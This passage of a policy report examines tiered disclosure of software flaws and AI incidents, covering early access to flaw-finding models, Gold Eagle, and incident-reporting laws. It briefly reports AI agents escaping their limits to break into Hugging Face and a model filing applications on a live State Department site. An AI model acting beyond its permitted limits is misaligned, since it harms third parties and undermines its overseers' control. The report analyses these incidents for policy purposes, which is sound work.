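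Another adviser, Jessica Hebenstreit, complained that OpenAI's report did not explain what defenders could do and that OpenAI had not set up a public working group to develop better practices. SAFE would assign that job to people outside the company that had the incident.

A shared exchange might also have identified the attacker sooner. From 16 July Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI had records of its agents escaping their limits but did not know where they had gone. An analyst with reports from both companies might have seen the connection before 20 July. Hugging Face helped to write the SAFE draft, but the analyst would have needed OpenAI's report as well.

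## Early access to models that find vulnerabilities

In the arrangements described so far, someone who already knows of a flaw or an incident decides whom to tell. Since April 2026, AI developers have also given selected organisations access to models that are unusually good at finding flaws, before most others can use anything comparable. These organisations can then look for flaws themselves rather than wait to be told about them.

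### Whether this is advance notice

Suppose the six companies from the hypothetical case get such a model on day 0, and the hospital can use a comparable one on day 120. If one of the six scans the model-serving library in the first week, it learns of the flaw almost four months before the hospital could find it the same way. Early access therefore has the same effect as tiered disclosure, and the 120 days work like a notice window.

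Early access differs from an embargo in how it ends. An embargo normally ends with a repair and a public description, so the hospital learns what is wrong and how to fix it. Early access ends when comparable models go on general release. Attackers then get the models too, and the hospital gets no warning about any particular flaw. The head start helps the hospital only if somebody has found the flaw and released a repair by then.

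A leak from an embargo exposes one flaw and can't be undone, whereas an intruder in a partner's account can use the model to search almost any software for flaws, but the developer can close the account.

Most partners use the model on their own code, where they can fix whatever they find. In that case, early access is more like a better testing tool than a warning. Early access becomes advance notice when a partner examines software that others also run, because the partner may know of a flaw before the software's maintainers do.

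### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The eleven launch partners it named were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), three security and networking firms (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

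On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not publish those requirements with the announcement. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also declined to name the new partners, though the data company Rubrik identified itself as one.

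Choosing partners by reach fits the earlier model's rough admission rule, that a newcomer is worth the added risk if it can prevent a lot of harm to others. But an organisation that many people depend on may be slow to repair its systems. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this point about critical infrastructure in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*. She also questioned whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and decide whom to invite.

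Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security. Of the donations, $2.5 million went to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The donations are small compared with the credits, though the credits may also pay for some repairs because the model can write patches as well as find flaws.

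### From a finding to publication

Partners deal with flaws in their own products. Anthropic itself scans open-source software and has a published procedure for what it finds.

The model first identifies a suspected flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and, if it is real, writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) describes this human review as the slowest step. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and these may include false alarms.

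Maintainers currently have 90 days before Anthropic publishes. Shorter deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*:

- **Critical and high-severity flaws:** 30 days.
- **All other flaws:** 45 days.
- **Flaws that attackers are already using:** seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

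A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 extra days on the first two deadlines. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A patch ends the waiting period early, but Anthropic generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can update. That delay protects users less than it once did because attackers can now study patches faster.

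Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings. Before it contacts a maintainer, it publishes only a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the details of the finding without revealing them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger entry is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew of a flaw, because the date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the entry appeared.

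Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, follows the ledger. On 9 June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August.

### Why fixing lags behind finding

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

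The figure of 10,000 may be too high, because the model tends to overrate severity. When people checked 1,752 open-source flaws that it had rated high or critical, they found that about 91% were real but only 62% were that serious. Anthropic did not say who rated the partners' flaws. If the partners relied on the model and it was wrong as often, the true number would be closer to 6,000.

The open-source figures are more complete.

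| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Coopersmith (2026) shared the May totals on a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. They were the latest available in early June. The November totals for reports are slightly lower than October's because Anthropic had found and removed many duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

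Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these are false alarms or flaws that maintainers will reasonably decide not to fix, so the number that need patching is smaller.

In May, Anthropic argued that the number of patches was low partly because most of the 90-day periods had only just begun. Those periods ended well before November. Anthropic also suspected that it was missing some fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them, which may still be true.

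The main cause is a shortage of people. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. As the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) points out, maintainers have to find the root cause of each flaw, design a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it on different systems and agree on a release date. They also have to read many worthless AI-generated reports before they can dismiss them.

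Companies that fix their own code work much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and did not need to coordinate with anyone outside the company.

In a later review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) is more sceptical of the findings themselves and recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos reported five findings in curl, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to outweigh the outside firms' reviews, which had confirmed 94% of more than 6,000 candidates by November. But the firms count a finding as real even if it is a duplicate or a maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so their rate overstates how many reports a maintainer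 will find useful.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too. The disclosure deadline seems to start when a flaw is reported to its maintainer, so a confirmed flaw that has not yet been reported has no deadline. Shorter deadlines from January will not help with those unreported flaws, and they may lead to more flaws being published without a patch.

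### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI accepts applications from a much wider group. It announced two tiers of its Daybreak programme on 10 August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals of security-related requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including tasks that closely resemble attacks.

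Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Companies and governments apply separately. Red is open only to approved businesses, with rare exceptions, and its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI says members of both tiers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI also describes a separate partner programme that lets security vendors build the models into products and services, so the hospital might benefit through a supplier.

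Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners mainly for the number of people who depend on them. Daybreak can also admit individual researchers. This gives smaller defenders a chance at access, but it means the programme depends on verifying many strangers' identities correctly.

On 19 August, users on OpenAI's forum began reporting that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue without warning. OpenAI accepted the blame, saying it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It did not accuse these users of misuse or say whether it should have approved them in the first place.

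OpenAI invited the affected users to reapply but did not guarantee they would regain access. It then rejected one user as ineligible after they had had access for more than a month, according to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Other users in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* said the new check failed repeatedly and then locked them out. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. It later began offering some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overturn a decision.

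OpenAI referred only to a limited set of users, and the forum posts don't establish how many there were or how many were professional researchers. The incident still shows a weakness of early access. A defender who loses access to a model may have to stop in the middle of an investigation, whereas a distributor removed from an embargo list keeps what it has already learned.

### How long the partners' lead lasted

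In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Government intervention also affected who could use the new models. The June export controls that took Fable 5 offline covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 too. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of American partners at the government's request, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

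By 10 August, four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI had released a model from that series, GPT-5.6 Sol, for general use. OpenAI's announcement that day did not compare Sol with Mythos Preview, so it is uncertain when ordinary users got a model as capable as the partners' one. The announcement did compare Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, and the results differed sharply between two kinds of work.

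The general model did better than the specialised one in a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI also measured how often each model would carry out advanced requests, such as building a working attack from several flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue access. These figures mostly reflect how often the models refuse rather than how capable they are.

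General release therefore seems to have reduced the lead in finding flaws much more than the lead in proving that an attack works. Proof matters to defenders because it can persuade a project to act, as it did with PHP2Shell.

The safeguards hinder attackers as well, so approved defenders may keep a lead over attackers even after a general release, provided that attackers cannot bypass the safeguards or find another model without them. But the safeguards also hinder defenders without approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were running into high refusal rates.

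Each new model can also restart the process. In late November, GPT-6 Sol refused fewer requests from Daybreak Blue members, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so only for Red members. The lasting benefit is the repairs made during the head start. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, and anyone who installed that version got the fixes without belonging to any programme.

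### A flaw in a shared library

Suppose one of the six companies is a Glasswing partner, scans the model-serving library with Mythos Preview, and finds the flaw on day 0. Thousands of non-members, including the hospital, run the same library.

The original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Read literally, the terms would have stopped the company from telling even the library's maintainers about them, although Anthropic could presumably have done so. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Tech Brew, the partners had asked for confidentiality.

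Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. Partners may now share findings with maintainers, other companies, regulators, the press and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The permitted recipients include government agencies, and since July the US government has run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. But Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that partners share at their own discretion. The norms limit how partners may disclose a flaw, and the published terms do not require them to disclose any.

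Anthropic's own deadlines don't fill the gap, because they cover only the flaws that Anthropic itself discovers.

| Situation | Anthropic finds the flaw (rules from January 2027) | A partner finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the maintainers | As soon as possible | At the partner's discretion |
| The maintainers don't reply | Outside coordinator after 15 days | No published rule |
| Telling the public | After 30 or 45 days, or when a patch is released | No published deadline |
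| Attackers are already using the flaw | Target of seven days | No published deadline |

Under the published rules, the company could fix its own copy on day 3 and tell nobody, although the partners' contracts are not public and may contain stricter duties.

It would have some reason to report the flaw anyway. If the maintainers adopt the repair, the company no longer has to reapply it to every new version of the library. Many partners also have security teams that routinely report flaws in other people's software. But reporting takes staff time, and a company in a hurry may put it off once its own servers are safe.

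Telling the maintainers at once poses little risk to the hospital, since a small group can start on a repair without alerting attackers, but long silence is much riskier. In the earlier example, even publishing the flaw without a patch becomes better than secrecy once there is a 20% chance that attackers know of it. If attackers had, for illustration, a 5% chance of finding it each month, they would reach that 20% after a little over four months. A partner with no deadline could stay silent for longer than that, so the hospital is better protected if Anthropic finds the flaw than if a partner does.

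## Governments as first recipients

In the hypothetical case, the researcher could have told a government agency on day 2 instead of telling six companies. Officials would then have decided whether to tell the library's maintainer, the other companies or the hospital next, and when. In this fourth form of tiered disclosure, the government is told first and chooses the later tiers. In the other three forms (closed sharing among peers, exchanges with open membership and early access to models), private organisations mostly make that choice.

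A government that receives reports first may connect related incidents sooner, because rival companies may show it records that they would not show each other. It can also reach water companies and rural clinics that no AI developer deals with. But officials may hold on to a report because secrecy rules cover it, because they have too few staff to process it, or because they want to use the flaw themselves. Other developers benefit only if officials pass the information on while it is still useful.

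Much of this reporting remains voluntary. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, and that governments are demanding change.

### Early government access to models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Agencies use a classified benchmark to test whether a model qualifies.

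A participating developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not set how long these partners can have the model before the public gets it, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days after the government first receives it.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter 30-day period because developers could comply without delaying releases. However, PHP's developers needed ten weeks to fix one difficult flaw, so a month's preview gives the government time to find many flaws but not to get most of them repaired.

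The order does not require agencies to tell anyone about flaws they find during the preview. Agencies share their assessments of models with developers and researchers "as appropriate". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, contrasts this with American allies that publish numerical results. A small developer can't learn from a classified benchmark how dangerous a competitor's model is, or which of the small developer's defences that model could defeat.

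Some organisations outside the partner group could still benefit. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The hypothetical hospital might qualify if it were small enough.

The order rules out using the framework as a licensing system. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, which gives other developers a reason to cooperate. The 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many models have gone through it or who the trusted partners are.

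### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The same order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA and CISA. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The White House (2026) said it had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws from across industries. In outline, a report goes through five steps:

1. Someone submits a flaw through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Anyone can do this, and the law firm Steptoe says that reports may be anonymous.
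2. Automated tools and AI remove duplicates, check the report and rank it.
3. A team of government and industry engineers decides what to fix first and works on repairs.
4. Gold Eagle sends confirmed findings and patches to software vendors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The flaw and any suggested fix appear publicly on VINCE.

Step 4 matters most to other developers, and it was the least finished at launch. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that administrators were still creating a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks. The government has not published a deadline for passing reports on. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot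 order anyone to make them.

AI and security companies, banks and utilities will use the platform, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The government has not named the participants, though Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it would take part. A developer that submits a flaw in its own product therefore doesn't know which competitors may see it before a patch exists.

Even where to send a report is a little confusing. Officials described VINCE as Gold Eagle's intake system, but a CISA fact sheet in August directed AI-found flaws to Gold Eagle and told people with other flaws to keep using VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that active security incidents should still be reported through the existing incident-reporting channels. After the Hugging Face break-in, a company following this advice would have reported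 the flaw in JFrog's software to Gold Eagle and the break-in through those other channels, and officials would have had to connect the two reports.

### Whether Gold Eagle can keep up

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said that automation and AI would analyse and prioritise reports before they reached CERT/CC. That would help with sorting, but less with persuading a vendor to act or testing a patch, which still take people.

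Experts disagree about how much of a problem sorting reports still is. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thinks worries about false reports are somewhat out of date because organisations have learned to use the new models better. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that checking and fixing flaws are still largely human work.

She also doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate searches, since it can coordinate only its own participants and researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She considers coordination among government agencies the more realistic goal.

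A central office cannot set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has called for "ruthless prioritization" because nobody can fix everything at once. The government can help because it may know which flaws foreign hackers are using, but the hospital knows which machines its patients depend on. A warning that explains who is attacking a flaw and how to block them would probably help the hospital more than the flaw's rank on a national list.

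A central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot", since breaking into one system could yield as much as breaking into a thousand organisations. The intruder who read vendor-sec's messages for weeks had similar access on a much smaller scale. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, recommend strict access controls, constant monitoring and a zero-trust design, in which the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. These measures would reduce the damage from a stolen account. Deleting or publishing flaws promptly after repair would also leave less to steal.

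**The choice of the Treasury** to lead Gold Eagle has also drawn criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Claude Mythos, but Moussouris said the department had neither the mission nor the relationships for this work. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, the agency Congress gave the job to. CISA replied in its fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, but it may lack the capacity to do so. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency was short of staff and leaders and had little influence on the response to models like Mythos.

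Gold Eagle also overlaps with private projects. The Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena coordinate work on open-source flaws, while IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement such efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. In the same article, Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, says it could reduce the disadvantage of local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, warns that companies may withhold information about unpatched flaws until they know what protection they would receive. Officials have said the clearinghouse depends on the 2015 sharing law.

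The critics were most positive about Gold Eagle's role once a fix exists. Lorenc said the government was well placed to tell people about a flaw and what they could do about it. This role needs little secrecy and helps people who would otherwise miss the patch. Moussouris advised the government to record repair rates and times at the start so that it could later show whether Gold Eagle had helped. The government has published no such figures. The evidence so far shows that the office accepts reports, but there is little evidence of how much information it passes on.

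### The CISA playbook and the proposed AI-ISAC

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, describes an earlier, simpler channel for AI developers and users to tell the agency about an incident or a vulnerability. It includes checklists of useful details, such as the affected system, what the attacker did and how the organisation responded. CISA can add information from other sources and warn other companies, agencies or foreign partners, within the limits of the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label.

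Under the playbook, CISA can pass information back to other developers, but it decides whether to do so and has no deadline. The playbook describes how to cooperate with the agency, but does not create a membership body or require anyone to report. CISA has since lost many of the staff who would handle this cooperation.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed a more permanent body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the national cyber director. It would be the first ISAC built around a technology rather than an industry. Members could also brief the government, which could then warn hospitals, banks and others.

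Early in 2026, Andersen said that several agencies were reviewing a draft plan and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to build a parallel group. Companies have since proposed SAFE and the new standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. No launch of the government's centre has become public.

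A private body already uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the government's proposal, and joining it does not give a company a place in the planned federal centre.

### The AI task force

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

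This became the first case for the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any harm.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of building a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force also began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

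For now, "must" expresses political pressure rather than a legal duty. The task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification", but it has not publicly defined a reportable incident or said when the reporting period starts. The start date matters in Anthropic's case because a rule could count from when the model filed applications, in May and August, or from the day the company noticed.

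On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during model training. Any developer can read these, so some lessons may spread even if individual reports stay secret. In November, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

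Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was missing from the announcement. A month later, he reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Its absence makes it harder to see how a warning would get from an AI company to a hospital. Hoefer argues that people will handle AI harms better if they work from a shared factual record. Michael's system could create one, but the public descriptions cover only warnings to the government, not what other developers would receive or when.

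### Compulsory reporting

Several laws leave companies less choice. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its scale.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Size threshold | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report on a flaw 14 days after a fix | National response team and ENISA | None, though small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline | Response teams in other affected EU countries; the maker tells affected users |
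| EU AI Act, most capable general models, since August 2025 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations | No routine sharing with other developers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, or less for deaths and major disruption | National market authority | None | European Commission and some national bodies |
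| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Above 10²⁶ operations | Other officials may see reports; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Above 10²⁶ operations | Yearly public reports |
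| China's vulnerability rules, since September 2021 | 48 hours | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | None | Police ministry and national response team; the maker tells affected users |

The dates for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, reflect the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026. The AI Act's incident rule for these systems is formally separate from the postponed chapters, but it covers little until the high-risk category applies.

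None of the AI laws guarantees that another developer will hear about an incident in time to prevent a similar one. A yearly summary might reveal a trend, but a jailbreak that works on several models could spread long before the summary appeared. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to returning information promptly, because a manufacturer must tell affected users once it learns of an attack.

**Reporting triggers matter more than deadlines.** California's law mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or that realise a catastrophic risk. Under narrow conditions, it also covers a model that deceives its developer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials placed the Hugging Face break-in below the threshold. The law's 15-day deadline therefore did not apply.

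OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in. GovAI, a research organisation, criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation. It also points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. This is fairly strong evidence that the reporting laws are not yet the main way lessons from incidents are shared, though confidential reports may have led to work that outsiders can't see.

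The size thresholds also miss incidents involving smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, respond to New York's new rules by describing a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers built using publicly available AI models. The worm adapted its strategy as it moved between devices. A criminal could build a similar one using a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, with no large developer monitoring its use. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that covers open models and agents too. A high threshold spares start-ups paperwork, and small companies need not all face a 72-hour legal duty. A public reporting channel for victims and researchers would catch some of these cases.

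Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent failures in AI tests came from faulty testing environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime. If the causes are this ordinary, one company's account of its mistake would help every other company that runs similar tests. A regime that kept such accounts inside an agency would waste much of their value.

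### The library flaw under EU and Chinese rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and China's rules both require makers to report vulnerabilities quickly, but they give governments very different sets of vulnerabilities. The EU requires a report only once the maker learns that someone is actively exploiting the vulnerability, whereas China requires one once the maker learns that the vulnerability exists.

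Suppose the company that maintains the hypothetical library sells it in both places. It hears of the flaw on day 2, learns on day 12 that intruders are exploiting it, and publishes a fix on day 30.

| Event | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government first hears | By day 13 | By day 4 |
| Government gets fuller details | By day 15 | No later fixed deadline |
| Final report | By day 44 | No later fixed deadline |
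| If nobody exploits the flaw before the fix | No compulsory report before the fix | Still by day 4 |

A European hospital that bought the library could hear about the problem soon after day 12, more than two weeks before the public notice, because the maker must inform affected users and tell them about any protective steps they can take. The hospital would not get this warning if nobody had noticed the attacks.

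For a flaw like PHP2Shell, the gap between the Chinese and EU reporting deadlines could be much longer. A software maker in PHP's position that learned of a working attack on 11 August would have had to tell the Chinese ministry by 13 August, about ten weeks before the patch. Under the EU rule, it could have waited until it had evidence of exploitation. European authorities would then have had less time to help, but they would also have held details of one fewer dangerous undisclosed flaw.

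Even the EU's narrower duty led dozens of security experts to warn, in an open letter in October 2023, that governments would gather details of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or thieves could steal. In exceptional cases, including when a coordinated disclosure is under way, the final law allows the response team that first receives a report to delay passing it to other countries. This reduces the number of people who know about the flaw, but the first government still learns of it.

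### When the recipient also exploits flaws

A company that leaks an embargoed flaw usually breaks a promise. A spy agency that uses one may be doing its job. The argument against state-first reporting has four steps:

1. A report tells the government about a flaw that nobody has repaired.
2. Some part of the same government wants such flaws for espionage, policing or war.
3. The flaw stays useful for those purposes only while the vendor has not fixed it, so the government has a reason to delay.
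4. The person who reported it can rarely find out whether anyone used it.

The earlier leak model put the chance of a leak among six companies at about 3%. If the researcher also tells an agency that has a 20% chance of using the flaw or passing it to attackers, the chance that someone hostile to the outsiders gets it rises to about 22%, about the same as if she had told 50 companies. The 20% is only an illustration. A spy agency would probably attack a few chosen targets rather than every hospital, so the expected harm to any one hospital could be lower than the model implies.

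Secret hacking tools can leak from the agencies that make them. The NSA reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool the next month. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Slow updating was also to blame, but an earlier warning to Microsoft would have given hospitals years instead of two months to install the patch.

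The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Under the process's 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Representatives from several departments then weigh the value of fixing the flaw against its value for intelligence and law enforcement, and consider the effects on business and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. If the agencies agree to disclose, they aim to tell the vendor within seven business days. Each year, they review the flaws they have kept secret.

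The process gives defenders a say they would not have if the NSA decided alone. But it has exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with private or foreign partners, and outsiders can check very little of the process. A government report for 2023 said that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that earlier reviews had decided to keep, but did not say how many they still held.

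It is also unclear how the process applies to Gold Eagle. *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* (Schlangen, 2026) points out that the public documents don't state who may delay telling a vendor about a reported flaw. This matters because the NSA is one of Gold Eagle's partners. The same flaw could also arrive by different routes. In one of the paper's examples, an industry partner and an independent researcher report the same flaw in a widely used network device on the same day.

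Schlangen wants Congress to make Gold Eagle record the source of each confirmed finding and, by default, notify the affected vendor immediately. The record would make it harder for an agency to claim a flaw that someone else volunteered as its own discovery. An agency that wanted to delay notification would have to argue for it in the equities process. These rules would not help much if agencies could get long delays in secret, so a maximum delay and a yearly count of delayed flaws would strengthen the proposal.

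A finder can already avoid part of the problem by telling the vendor before or at the same time as the government. The government can still exploit the flaw, but it can no longer stop the vendor from starting a fix. Telling the vendor this early is harder for a finder who relies on the clearinghouse to find the right maintainer or to handle hundreds of AI-generated findings.

Evidence from China shows how reports to a government can reach attackers. China's 2021 rules forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so the Chinese government may know of a flaw that foreign defenders don't know about. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the industry ministry shares reports with China's national response team. That team's partners included a regional office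 of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, and a company with past links to military hacking.

Microsoft went further in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, saying that Chinese groups had increased their use of previously unknown flaws and that the new rules were a likely reason. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence by itself, because those groups also had their own researchers and could buy flaws from others.

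People who find flaws can face pressure to tell the government quickly. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud employee found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, and reported it to the tool's maintainers, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The Chinese industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The 48-hour rule applies to makers, and Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the ministry seems to have expected more than the rule required.

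None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. Such proof would probably have to come from inside the Chinese government. The known route to the spy agency is still a good reason to expect that some reported flaws are used in offensive work, especially since the ministry receives them before a fix exists. Reporting to Gold Eagle, by contrast, is voluntary, and American researchers remain free to warn foreign vendors. But Gold Eagle's partners also include an agency that exploits flaws, and the US government has published no rule that would stop that agency from using a report before the vendor hears of it.

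## What membership costs in money, staff and security

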